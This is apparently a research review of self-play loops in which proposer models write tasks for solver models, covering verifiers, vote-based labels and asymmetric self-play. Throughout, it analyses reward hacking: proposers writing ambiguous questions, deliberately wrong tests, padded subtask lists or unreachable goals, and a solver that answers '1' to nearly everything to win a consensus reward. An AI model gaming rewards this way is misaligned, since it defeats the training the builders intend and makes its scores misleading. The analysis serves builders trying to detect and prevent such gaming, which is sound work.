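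With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the solver reached shared wrong answers in fewer steps when the proposer was marked against the executor than when it was marked against its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a proposer marked against the executor writes cleaner, better-defined programs, so the solver's samples agree sooner. Since nothing rewards the solver for being right, the cleaner programs only help it reach a consensus. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards worked well. The evidence for the paradox is a difference in speed between two Python runs that both ended near zero. In the twin language, the solver ended higher with the proposer marked against the executor, at 0.38 rather than 0.18.

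### When some invalid tasks leak through

A real gate will make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also let through a fixed share of the tasks that the gate would have rejected. They used the weakest pair of rewards, in which the solver was rewarded for agreement and the proposer was scored against its own claims. Letting through 5 per cent of these tasks lowered validation accuracy on the solver's own kind of task only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Validation accuracy was still 0.651 when 20 per cent got through, then fell to 0.004 at 40 per cent.

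A builder who watched only the validation score would have missed the early warning. The damage also looked worse on some validation sets than on others. On a broader mixture of tasks, the model with a 40 per cent leak scored 0.329, which Pu and colleagues describe as near the starting score of 0.313. Training with a strict gate had raised the score to 0.619, so the leak removed nearly all the benefit of training.

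Starting with a strict gate and loosening it later did not help. One run used the strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5 per cent leak. Its accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. This is odd because the same leak from the start had barely reduced accuracy. These also look like single runs, so it would be unwise to treat any particular leak rate as safe.

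The share of invalid tasks in the pool depends on both the leak rate and the share of proposals that are invalid. If 20 per cent of proposals are invalid, a 5 per cent leak makes about 1 per cent of the admitted tasks invalid. If 90 per cent of proposals are invalid, the same leak raises that to 31 per cent. A gate that works well on an untrained proposer could therefore fail later, even if unchanged, if the reward encourages invalid tasks.

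### Bad tasks sought out, or merely let in?

Pu and colleagues had no frozen proposer for comparison, so they can't show that the proposer learned to write unstable programs. The reward favours such programs because the solver often gets them wrong. But the starting model already writes some, and with the gate off, these enter the pool from the first step. They could ruin the solver before the reward has changed the proposer much.

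Their two explanations are also hard to reconcile. They attribute the faster collapse to a proposer that was marked against the executor and concentrated on clean programs. They attribute the executor-marked solver's failure to a pool full of ambiguous programs, but in one of those runs the proposer had exactly the same reward. The different solvers might account for this, but the reward formula alone can't. The formula also stops favoring any kind of program after a complete collapse, because the solver then fails every task and each one earns the proposer 1, so any drift the reward caused must have happened earlier.

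Three runs without a gate would separate the possibilities:

- one with a frozen proposer, which has to be a separate copy of the starting model if the two roles normally share a network;
- one with a proposer trained on 1 minus the solve rate, as before;
- one with a proposer trained on the same reward, except that it earns nothing for tasks the gate would have rejected, even though those tasks still enter the pool.

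The builder would count unstable programs at each step before the solver collapses. A count that rises only under the ordinary reward would be good evidence of gaming. If the count stays level in all three runs and the solver collapses anyway, pollution is enough to explain the result. The example tasks in the proposer's prompt should also stay fixed, because otherwise the proposer might copy bad programs from the pool, and their number would grow even without a reward.

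In the runs with a strict gate, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's outputs entered the pool late in training, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the older tasks. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer running out of new problems at a suitable difficulty. The acceptance rate would also fall if the proposer drifted towards tasks that the gate rejects, so logging the reason for each rejection would help a builder tell the two causes apart. Loosening the gate is not a good remedy for the shortage, because the strictest setting gave the best accuracy. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside.

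### Stricter verifiers

Formal verification removes most of an executor's loopholes. Ordinary tests cover only a few inputs, so a program that should recognise prime numbers can pass a single test on the number 3 by checking whether its input equals 3. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs in Verus, a version of the Rust language with machine-checked proofs. The proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs a function accepts and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the function and enough of a proof for the verifier to confirm that the function meets the specification on every permitted input.

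The verifier is sound, meaning any program it accepts meets the specification. When Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its programs instead of only the verified ones, its success rate with one attempt fell from 65.6 to 31.8 per cent on the problems that had seeded the loop, and from 25.3 to 11.3 per cent and 16.2 to 7.8 per cent on two other sets.

They also check each specification before the solver sees it, and only 47.7 per cent of the distinct ones passed. Removing this check did not lower performance, but the solver's attempts used 2.1 times as much compute. Unlike Pu and colleagues' solver, this one trains only on verified successes, which would explain why the two results seem opposite. Nobody can write a verified program for a specification that doesn't compile, so a malformed one wastes attempts without entering the training data. Pu and colleagues' solver could earn rewards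 on an invalid task by agreeing with itself or by happening to match an unstable output.

The check on specifications is weaker than the check on programs. It attaches a dummy function to the specification and tells Verus to trust the function without examining it. Passing this check doesn't show that a specification is logically consistent, although Wilf and colleagues say it does. A specification that requires a result to be both above 5 and below 3 would pass, even though no function that returns a result could satisfy it. If the conditions on the input contradict each other, no input is permitted, so every program satisfies the specification. A specification can also be consistent but too loose. For example, if it requires only that the output be sorted, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

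None of this tests how the verifier holds up against gaming, because Wilf and colleagues never train their proposer. They show it earlier specifications labelled by difficulty and ask for a new one that is easy, medium, hard or impossible. The verifier is incomplete, so it sometimes rejects a correct program because it can't find the proof, and a trained proposer could exploit this. Wilf and colleagues avoid punishing the solver for such rejections by training it only on successes. A reward based on difficulty would still count them as failures, and so would reward the proposer for specifications whose correct programs are hard to verify.

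In *Explorer-Zero*, the proposer acts in simulated households, science experiments and phone-style apps, and the state it reaches becomes the reference for marking the solver. A rule-based gate then rejects any task that lacks a final description, repeats a subtask, or mentions an app or object the proposer never used. The proposer gets no reward for a rejected task.

In the app environment, the share of tasks that passed rose from about 45 to 80 per cent during training. The proposer evidently learned to satisfy the rules, but no comparison run rewarded it for rejected tasks, so the effect of giving them zero reward is uncertain. The solver improved too. With the 30-billion-parameter model, it completed 59.7 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 62.7 per cent when trained on tasks that people wrote. A version that wrote each task without exploring, and used the solver's most common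 final state as the reference, reached 29.5 per cent, but it also lacked subtask rewards. A version that explored but lacked those rewards reached 45.8 per cent.

Other loops test the marking code. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) allows for impossible or ambiguous proposals by giving each task a verification function, which the loop checks before training. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, runs each task's evaluator on states whose correct marks are known. The evaluator must give 0 to the starting state, 1 to a successful state, and less than 1 to every near miss. If it fails, a model rewrites it, and the loop discards the task after two unsuccessful repairs. This catches an evaluator that accepts everything, whereas running the code twice never would. The protection depends on how many kinds of near miss the loop generates.

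### Valid tasks with nothing to teach

A task can pass all of these checks and still be useless. Zhao and colleagues once required new programs to use earlier ones as components, hoping that difficulty would build up. The model often wrote programs that returned the earlier program's result unchanged. Such a program ran, gave stable outputs and used its component, but it was no harder than the earlier one. A reward for difficulty doesn't favor programs like this, so the model was probably taking a shortcut in following the instruction rather than gaming the reward.

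*Explorer-Zero* includes an example in which the proposer gained reward by padding its list of subtasks. The proposer receives a reward of 0.3 for each distinct subtask it declares and at most 1 for difficulty. In one music-app task, it declared "logging in" as a subtask, although it was instructed not to count such setup, and the gate accepted this. It also declared that it had created a playlist and added songs before it had added any. The saved state was an empty playlist, so the solver could earn credit for that subtask without choosing a song. One example doesn't show that padding became common. A stricter count that excludes logging in and similar setup still rose from 0.55 to 1.22 subtasks per task, so much of the growth in declared subtasks was probably real.

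Stronger proof checking doesn't solve this problem either, since Bailey and colleagues' contrived theorems were valid in Lean. It also isn't safe to remove whatever looks useless from a task. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some programs gave away the answer in variables defined outside the function, but when they removed these variables, the solver's performance on self-play tasks dropped. Removing explanatory comments also hurt performance. They suggest that comments act as hints that make some impossible tasks solvable, and that the solver may still practise useful reasoning when it can see the answer. Because they edited the programs after the proposer had written them, the proposer may also have been rewarded for tasks that differed from its own. They left both the comments and the variables in.

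## Getting a reference answer when no program can supply one

Running code gives a reference answer only when the task is a program. For a competition problem or a question in words, the builder needs another source, and the easiest is a vote among the solver's own answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues built an influential training loop around such a vote in *R-Zero* (2025), and *Learning What to Practice* (2026) still uses R-Zero's reward.

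R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model and trains them in turn:

1. The proposer writes a mathematics question. Its prompt asks for one that fewer than 30 per cent of advanced high-school students could solve. The prompt also asks for the final answer, but the loop ignores it.
2. The solver, frozen for now, answers the question ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and p̂ is the share of the ten answers that match it.
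3. The proposer earns 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|, minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the batch. Before the penalty, it earns 1 if five answers match, 0.6 if three or seven match, and 0 if all ten do.
4. After five training steps, the proposer writes 8,000 candidate questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and the loop keeps those with 3 to 7 matching answers.
5. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps. Each answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. The proposer then trains against the improved solver.

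Huang and colleagues call p̂ the solver's accuracy, but it measures agreement among the solver's own answers. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) adapts R-Zero to train a model to use tools on images, but objects that R-Zero's reward "captures only how confused the solver is".

The argument for putting the peak at one half has the same weakness. Huang and colleagues cite a result that the gap between the solver's current behaviour and the behaviour that is best at earning the reward is at least p̂(1 − p̂)/(2β²), where β is a fixed training setting. This bound is largest at p̂ = 1/2. But the solver is rewarded for matching the pseudo-label, so a large bound means that it has a lot to learn about matching the label, even if the label is wrong.

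### A question with two readings

In the earlier example, a shop cuts an £80 price by 20 per cent and then by 10 per cent more. If the solver never makes an arithmetic mistake but takes each reading of the second cut half the time, its ten answers divide between £56 and £57.60 like ten coin tosses.

| Split of the ten answers | Probability | Proposer's reward | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
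| 5–5 | 24.6% | 1.0 | Yes |
| 6–4 | 41.0% | 0.8 | Yes |
| 7–3 | 23.4% | 0.6 | Yes |
| 8–2 | 8.8% | 0.4 | No |
| 9–1 | 2.0% | 0.2 | No |
| 10–0 | 0.2% | 0 | No |

The question receives an average reward of 0.75 and passes the filter 89 per cent of the time. Its label is equally likely to match either reading, so the solver learns to prefer whichever one was selected by chance.

Suppose the solver gets a sound question right half the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice. The number of right answers follows the same coin-toss pattern, so the question also earns about 0.75 and passes 89 per cent of the time. It would earn no more at any other solve probability. The label is nearly always correct in this case, but the proposer gets no extra reward for that.

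Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also controls quality, because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or ill-posed, or its label is unreliable. But the filter catches ambiguity only when it produces many different answers. With two possible answers, the more common one always appears at least five times, so the filter's lower limit never rejects the question. Repeating this calculation with more equally likely answers shows how much ambiguity the filter lets through.

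| Equally likely answers | Average reward | Passes the filter | Chance that the label is any given answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 89% | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 99% | 1 in 3 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 60% | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 22% | 1 in 20 |

A question with three equally likely interpretations receives a higher reward than any sound question whose wrong answers are scattered. The filter works only when the answers are spread very widely.

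The repetition penalty gives little protection either. It groups questions by shared wording and lowers each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. A proposer that kept asking about successive discounts in the same words would lose reward, but it could use the same ambiguity in questions about wages, rainfall and train times. *R-Diverse* (2026) compares questions by the skills they exercise instead of by their wording, which would make it harder to reuse an ambiguity this way but would not make any single question clearer.

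### R-Zero's gains and its later decline

Despite the loophole, R-Zero works for a while. Over three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 per cent, and an 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 49.2 to 54.7 per cent. Two models from another family gained 2.7 and 2.1 points. The 4-billion-parameter model also gained 7.5 points on general reasoning, although its training questions were all mathematical.

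Training the proposer accounted for much of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain. After one round, it scored 48.1, compared with 44.4 when an untrained proposer wrote the questions. The difference was only 1.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.3 for the smaller model from the other family.

When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, the general-reasoning average fell by 4.5 points according to their results table, or by more than 6 according to their text. The filter evidently helps, but it removes questions that are too easy or too hard as well as questions with unreliable labels, so this comparison doesn't show that it removes ambiguous questions.

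A fourth round made the 4-billion-parameter model worse. Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels by having stronger models answer samples of the questions and counting how often the answers matched.

| Solver training steps | Mathematics average | Labels correct, judged by GPT-4o | Labels correct, judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 30 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 45 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
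| 60 | 46.5 | Not measured | 42% |

The two judges' figures differ by 14 points at step 45, too large a gap to attribute to chance with samples of 200 and 500 questions. Huang and colleagues treated GPT-4o as a perfect annotator, but it can also make mistakes on hard questions, perhaps some of the same ones as the solver. The exact level is therefore uncertain, though both sets of figures show a steep decline.

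Smaller models peaked sooner, and one with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse after the first round. A 4-billion-parameter model that used one set of weights for both roles also declined after the first round, and its label accuracy fell to 33 per cent by the third. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model setting its own questions becomes overconfident in its answers. Keeping the two roles in separate networks is an easy precaution against this.

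### How much of the decline is gaming?

Label accuracy could fall because the proposer learned to write ambiguous questions, or because it wrote sound questions that were too hard for the solver's vote to get right. Huang and colleagues don't report how many questions were ambiguous, and the two causes can't be separated using their measurements. If a question has two answers, GPT-4o still gives only one, so it will match a label picked at random from the two about half the time. The solver from step 15 matched GPT-4o on 59 per cent of the first round's questions and 47 per cent of the third's. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions became harder, but more ambiguity would produce the same drop.

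The size of the decline, however, roughly limits how much of it ambiguity can explain. Suppose the only change between steps 15 and 45 was that questions with two readings, whose labels are right half the time, replaced some sound questions. They would have to make up 55 per cent of the set to lower accuracy from 79 to 63 per cent. Even a set made up entirely of such questions would score 50 per cent, which is still above Gemini's figures of 49 and then 42. Two-way ambiguity therefore can't be the whole explanation, although questions with three or more readings could lower accuracy further.

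Difficulty alone can make a majority vote wrong. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models on questions about videos and computes the answers by running code, so it can check whether a vote would have been right. In 52.5 per cent of 7,420 groups of eight answers, the majority would have given the wrong label. In 26.3 per cent of the groups, at least one sample chose the right option but lost the vote. In 14.8 per cent, all eight chose the same wrong option. R-Zero's filter would reject those unanimous mistakes as too easy, but would keep many of the other wrong labels.

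Hard questions therefore seem likely to explain more of the decline than questions that look deliberately ambiguous. The reward still makes the decline worse, because the reward is highest when half the solver's answers disagree with the label, and a vote that close is weak evidence that the label is right. A hard question with a wrong label can be as useless for training as an ambiguous one, and the proposer gets the same reward for it. There are also a few direct reports of gaming. *Tool-R0* (2026), a loop that trains models to call software tools, found rare cases in which the proposer's tasks passed every check but gave the solver poor training. These cases became less common with stronger base models.

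Something other than wrong labels may eventually lower the solver's score. Huang and colleagues point out that the 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71 per cent of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49 per cent were. They suggest that training on self-generated data may reduce the model's diversity or amplify its biases. This is possible, but the two models' different thresholds don't rule out label errors, since larger models may tolerate more of them.

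A builder could test this with the questions from the last round. A stronger model would correct the labels and mark any question with two defensible answers. One copy of the solver would then train on the original set, a second on the corrected set, and a third on the corrected set without the ambiguous questions. If all three got worse, neither wrong labels nor ambiguity would be the main cause.

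### When the solver games the vote

Voting can also fail when every question is sound. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 human-written mathematics problems without using their answers. The model answered each problem eight times and earned a point for each answer that matched the majority, plus a point for correct formatting. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, almost the maximum of 2, while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent. By the end it answered 1 to nearly every problem, which is correct for about 2.4 per cent of them.

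Training strengthened the majority answer whether or not it was right, as it did when Pu and colleagues switched off their validity gate and rewarded agreement. Here the collapse also spread from problem to problem. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so making "1" a more likely answer to one problem made it more likely on others, where it then won more votes. Once "1" dominated, any other answer lost the vote and training made it less likely.

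Changing only the final answer also keeps the penalty small, because the training penalises every token that departs from the original model's behaviour, and an answer has far fewer tokens than the reasoning before it. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a sum was −5/3 and then gave its answer as 1.

Ye and colleagues' fix leaves the answer's tokens out of the update, so training can raise agreement only by changing the reasoning. Together with two refinements to the reward, it brought the average on nine benchmarks to 35.2 per cent, close to the 35.6 from training on the true answers and above the 32.6 that ordinary voting reached at its best checkpoint. The fix also helped a 14-billion-parameter model. Under ordinary voting, the model's accuracy rose from 76.3 to 79.8 per cent and then fell to 75.1, while with the fix it finished at 80.3.

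Taking more samples does not make up for a missing refinement, because extra votes measure the model's preferences more precisely without correcting them. With the answer tokens masked but one of the refinements left out, raising the number of answers per problem from 8 to 64 took five times as long and left the average at 34.4.

R-Zero has some protection against this collapse. If its solver answered 1 to everything, all ten answers would match, the proposer would get no reward, and the filter would reject every question. Masking the answer tokens doesn't help with ambiguous questions, because the solver would still learn whichever line of reasoning led to the more popular reading.

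### Using tests or documents instead of a vote

For arithmetic and algebra, Chen and colleagues chose not to have the proposer answer its own questions, because it shares weights with the solver and its answers deserve no more trust than the solver's. They use a vote among four samples instead, and their all-or-nothing reward favours ambiguity even more than R-Zero's does. A question with two equally likely answers gets the reward 87.5 per cent of the time, while a sound question whose wrong answers all differ gets it at most 70 per cent of the time, when each sample has about a 63 per cent chance of being correct.

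One of their sample questions has this kind of ambiguity. At step 20, the proposer asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The exact value is about 235.69, but the solver rounded the division down and answered 235. The question included no instruction about rounding. If most of the samples had rounded down, 235 would have counted as the correct answer.

The model's accuracy on linear equations still rose from 44.0 to 60.0 per cent, although a version rewarded only for correct formatting reached 55.3. These scores come from the best point in each run of 100 steps, so a late decline would not show up in them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model keeps agreeing on a wrong answer, nothing in the loop will correct it.

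For programming tasks, the proposer writes five tests along with each problem, because checking a program is usually easier than writing one. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the proposer's reward is 1 if the program passes some but not all of them. The proposer can easily exploit this by giving one test the wrong expected output. A perfect program then passes four of the five tests, so the proposer gets its full reward however good the solver becomes. A wrong test harms the solver's training less than a wrong vote would, since a correct program usually still scores higher than a faulty one. Running a reference solution against the tests would expose the error, but the proposer doesn't have to supply one.

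*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes the reference answers from documents. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question and answer based on it. The solver sees only the question. The proposer's reward depends on how many of the solver's eight answers match the reference answer, and is highest when half of them do.

Documents clearly helped, as a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.9 per cent on eleven benchmarks with them and 40.7 without. Rewarding the proposer helped less. In the main comparison, the full loop raised the average from 35.8 to 44.9, while using a fixed 32-billion-parameter model to write questions from documents raised it to 43.0.

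Liu and colleagues also compared reward formulas. R-Zero's formula scored 43.6, slightly below their own. They report a much lower 40.7 for the formula from *Absolute Zero*, but its scores match those of the complete *Absolute Zero* system on all eleven benchmarks. They were therefore probably comparing two systems, so the result is poor evidence that a reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half is better than a reward of 1 minus the solve rate.

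Basing the answer on a document makes it less arbitrary, but the question can still be ambiguous. If a question has two readings and the document supports one, a solver that picks between them at random is right half the time. The proposer then gets an average reward of 0.91, the same as for a sound question with that success rate. The proposer is prompted to write questions that make sense without the document, but the validity check covers only the format. The proposer could therefore get rewarded for leaving out a date or definition that the solver needs. *WIST* (2026), a similar loop based on web pages, penalises question-and-answer pairs that it can't verify, but a pair can be verifiable against the page even when the solver has to guess.

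The link to the document also weakens as the questions become harder. Given a passage about the solar system, Liu and colleagues' proposer first generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later in training, it generated a question about the distance between an invented planet and its star. The planet had a moon 374,000 km away, and the reference answer was the real distance from Earth to the Sun. The invented figures give about 149.7 million km, close enough to the document's 149.6 million for a multiple-choice question. With other figures, the reference answer could have been wrong for the question despite being correct for the solar system.

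### Rewarding disagreement among several solvers

A single solver can agree with itself because it has a consistent bias. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) therefore adds a second model to R-Zero. It uses three solvers. Two are the same trained model at different levels of sampling randomness, and the third is a model from a different family. Each solver gives ten answers, and its most common answer becomes its choice. The proposer gets a disagreement score of 0 if all three choices match, 0.58 if only two match, and 1 if they all differ. Half of this score is added to a reward for uncertainty across all thirty answers.

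Ambiguity can raise this score as easily as difficulty can. In Selvendran and Zhang's example, two solvers answer A ten times out of ten and the third answers B ten times out of ten. The proposer receives 0.33 for uncertainty and 0.29 for disagreement. The question may expose a real difference between models, as they suggest, but a question with two readings would give the same result if different model families consistently chose different ones. The average disagreement score rose from 0.61 to 0.72 over eight batches, but the measurements don't show whether the questions became harder or less clear.

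The solver trained on these questions scored 1.34 points higher on competition mathematics than one from R-Zero's first round, but 0.60 points lower on grade-school word problems. The new reward was used in an extra round of proposer training that the comparison model didn't have, so some of the gain may come from that round itself. Selvendran and Zhang tested only one such round, too few to show whether the reward prevents R-Zero's later decline.

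They also still label the questions by majority vote, so the second model influences which questions the proposer writes but doesn't make the answers more reliable. A builder could instead keep a question only if both model families reach the same answer. This would remove many questions that the two answer differently out of habit, but also some hard questions that only one of them can solve. It would still miss any mistake or interpretation of the question that both models share.

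## Making the proposer show that its task can be solved

A developer can require someone to solve a task before the proposer is rewarded for it, because a vote among solvers doesn't show whether a task is hard or impossible. Robotics researchers tried this years before anyone trained language models on problems the models had written, and they ran into many of the same loopholes.

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, designed a loop in which the proposer, Alice, sets a task by doing it. Alice acts in a simulated environment and then stops. The solver, Bob, must either undo what Alice did or, if the simulator can be reset, repeat it from the same starting point. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

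Alice: γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob: −γ × t_B

where γ is a scaling constant. The two share a limit of t_max steps, and if Bob runs out of time, t_B counts as t_max − t_A.

Subtracting t_A gives Alice a larger reward for short tasks. In one maze, Alice and Bob shared 80 steps. A task that took Alice 5 steps and that Bob failed would earn her 75 − 5 = 70 before scaling, while one that took her 30 steps would earn 50 − 30 = 20. Alice therefore earns most from the simplest task that Bob can't yet do, which should be just beyond his current ability. The subtraction also keeps Alice from gaining by using up the shared steps. If she used 50, Bob would have only 30 left, perhaps too few for anyone to repeat the task, but Alice would earn nothing.

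Bob can always repeat a task from the same start in principle, because Alice has just done it, but he may not be able to undo it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues point out that if an action takes much longer to undo than to do, Alice's best policy may be to concentrate on that one challenge. She would keep getting rewards for it even after Bob had learned the fastest way to undo it.

### When Alice has nothing left to earn

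In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) tried the scheme on a point moving through a maze. Alice started at the goal and moved away, and Bob had to get back. Bob sometimes improved faster than Alice and returned in fewer steps than she had taken, so Alice received no reward.

They reproduced the problem with an artificial Bob that could return from anywhere within a set radius. After ten rounds of training, Alice had settled on one small patch just outside the radius. When they widened the radius, every place Alice visited earned zero. With no differences in reward to learn from, Alice stayed where it was. In the maze itself, Bob learned to reach the goal from at most 40 per cent of the starting points.

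Alice gained nothing by this, so it isn't gaming. It happened partly because Alice chose its movements from a single bell curve and so tended to head in one direction. A language model is less likely to narrow in that way because it can write many kinds of task at once, but it too would learn nothing from a batch of tasks that all earned zero.

### A robot arm that never has to aim

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) removed time from the reward. The OpenAI team trained a simulated robot arm to rearrange objects on a table. Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, and the final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Alice gets a reward of 5 if Bob fails and nothing if Bob succeeds. In their setup, this worked about as well as rewarding extra time.

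Alice's reward also depends on checks of the goal. If Alice moves nothing or knocks an object off the table, the goal is invalid and earns 0. A valid goal earns an extra 1, but Alice loses 3 if any object ends up outside the area that the arm can reach and the camera can see. A valid goal inside that area therefore earns Alice 6 if Bob fails and 1 if Bob succeeds, while one outside it earns 3 if Bob fails and −2 if Bob succeeds.

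Despite the penalty, putting an object out of reach increases the proposer's expected reward if it raises Bob's failure rate by more than 60 percentage points, which becomes easier as Bob masters the ordinary goals. A larger penalty would remove this incentive, but someone must still anticipate each kind of bad goal. Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, used a similar hand-written penalty for goals outside a cube-shaped workspace 35 centimetres across.

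Alice also has an advantage over Bob because it doesn't have to aim for a particular arrangement. Wherever the objects come to rest becomes the goal, and Bob has to place each one within 4 centimetres and about 11 degrees of that position. Alice can easily scatter three blocks with a clumsy push, but the result is very hard for Bob to copy. The push shows that the arrangement can be reached, but not that anyone could reach it deliberately.

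When Bob fails, it also trains to imitate Alice's demonstration, so it can learn even from tasks it never solves. Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks with this method, although training directly on those tasks had failed even with hand-designed lessons. Without the imitation, Bob failed every held-out task, including pushing a block to a set position.

### Paying for the gap between two students

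If Alice's solution can depend on an advantage that Bob lacks, a builder can give the task to a second student instead. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, called their version PAIRED. A proposer builds a maze by placing the walls, the start and the goal. The student they want to train, the protagonist, attempts it, and so does a second student, the antagonist. The proposer earns

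antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

The proposer gets no reward for an impossible maze because both students fail. If students score higher for finishing sooner, the proposer gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with rewarding the proposer only for the protagonist's failure, which encouraged the proposer to wall off the goal. On two difficult mazes designed by people, the protagonist trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40 and 18 per cent of 50 trials. The protagonist whose proposer was rewarded only for its failure reached the goal in 10 and 0 per cent, and one trained on random mazes never reached it.

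If the antagonist is weak, the proposer gets no reward for mazes that are possible but beyond the antagonist's ability, so it learns to avoid them. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its worst shortfall, but only if the proposer and antagonist find their best joint strategy. Without that assumption, they can show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist, which guarantees little when the antagonist is weak.

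The gap also widens if the protagonist does badly for reasons unrelated to skill. PAIRED limits this by training the protagonist to close the gap. But if a builder saved money by measuring the gap against a frozen older model with a shorter answer limit, the proposer could earn its reward by asking for anything that takes a long answer.

Luck can create a gap too. To make the reward less noisy, Dennis and colleagues subtract the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best run. Suppose that both students pass a task with probability p, score 1 or 0, and the antagonist gets n runs. The antagonist's best score averages 1 − (1 − p)^n and the protagonist's score averages p, so the expected reward is

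1 − p − (1 − p)^n.

This is the same expression as the expected difficulty reward for n attempts. With eight runs, a task that anyone passes by chance 26 per cent of the time would earn 0.65, even though the students are equally good. The random test that Wei and colleagues describe would therefore work as well here as against a solve-rate reward. Subtracting one average from the other would remove this bias but make the reward noisier.

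### A teacher that controls all the traffic

Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, give the clearest account of a demonstrator's private advantage. Their teacher takes over some of the cars in a traffic scene and tries to make the cars that the student drives collide. The teacher then drives every car from the same starting positions and has to avoid a collision. Its reward is

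collisions among the student's cars − collisions when the teacher drives everything + a bonus for realistic driving.

The teacher could exploit its control of both the hostile car and the student's car. The hostile car could swerve into the student's path but let the student's car pass when the teacher was driving it. The scene would then count as solvable even if no student could have escaped.

Zhang and colleagues made two changes to prevent this:

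- **Splitting the teacher.** One part, the adversary, drives the hostile cars, and another, the demonstrator, drives the cars that the student would control. The demonstrator has the same design as the student. It also doesn't know which car each hostile one is targeting, so the student could in principle learn anything it does.
- **Replaying the moves.** The loop records the hostile cars' actions in one version of the scene and replays them in the other, so the demonstrator and the student face the same moves.

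They tested the student on recorded highway traffic and on more than 100 dangerous scenes that people had designed.

| Restrictions on the teacher | Collisions in highway traffic | Collisions in dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29% | 1.3% |
| Split only | 0.09% | 12.4% |
| Replay only | 0.07% | 12.4% |
| Both | 0.00% | 8.8% |

The restrictions removed the few collisions in ordinary traffic but made the student worse in dangerous scenes. Zhang and colleagues think that the unrestricted teacher overestimated how many of its scenes were solvable, and that the student became overcautious from practising on scenes that couldn't be solved. When they dropped the requirement to show a solution, the student drove in a similar way, with unnecessary and extreme swerves, which supports their explanation. However, they inferred this explanation from how the student drove, and didn't count the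 scenes that only the teacher could solve.

Another comparison shows that a proof of solvability can achieve little on its own. Without the realism bonus, requiring a solution barely reduced highway collisions, from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent, and collisions in dangerous scenes rose from 16.4 to 18.6 per cent. The requirement reduced highway collisions to zero only when the teacher also had to drive realistically.

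### Setters and teachers for language models

*SAGE* applies Alice's rule to mathematics and code. One copy of a language model, the setter, writes a problem and predicts the answer. Another copy tries to solve the problem. The setter earns a reward only if its answer is right and the other copy's is wrong. The coding game checks answers by running the program, and the mathematics game uses an outside language model as the judge.

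Requiring the setter to solve its own problem discourages problems that depend on luck, because the setter has to be lucky too. If each copy independently has probability p of being right, the chance that the setter is right and the other copy is wrong is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The setter would earn far more from a sound problem that it always gets right and the other copy usually fails.

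Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters gained up to 10 per cent on a mathematics benchmark and 8 per cent on a coding one. Removing the opponent but keeping the rewards from running code reduced the improvement by 40 to 70 per cent. The opponent therefore matters, but this comparison doesn't test whether requiring the setter to provide its own answer helps.

The proposer can also have information that the solver lacks. It can start from an answer and build a problem around it, much as SPICE's proposer works from a document that the solver isn't given. Wei and colleagues' bug-writing proposer has the same kind of advantage, because it has access to the original code that would repair each bug.

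In *SWE-growth*, Liang and colleagues therefore gave the bugs to a frozen teacher, a separate 35-billion-parameter model that had no part in writing them. The student attempts each valid bug four times. Unless it succeeds every time, the teacher also makes four attempts, with the same inputs, tools and limit on its actions. A bug is then useful in either of two cases:

- If the student always fails and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student trains on the teacher's successful repairs.
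- If the student, after that training, sometimes succeeds but does so less often than the teacher, the student practises on the bug by reinforcement learning.

The proposer gets a reward of 1 for a bug in either group, 0 for any other valid bug, and a penalty of up to 1 for an invalid bug.

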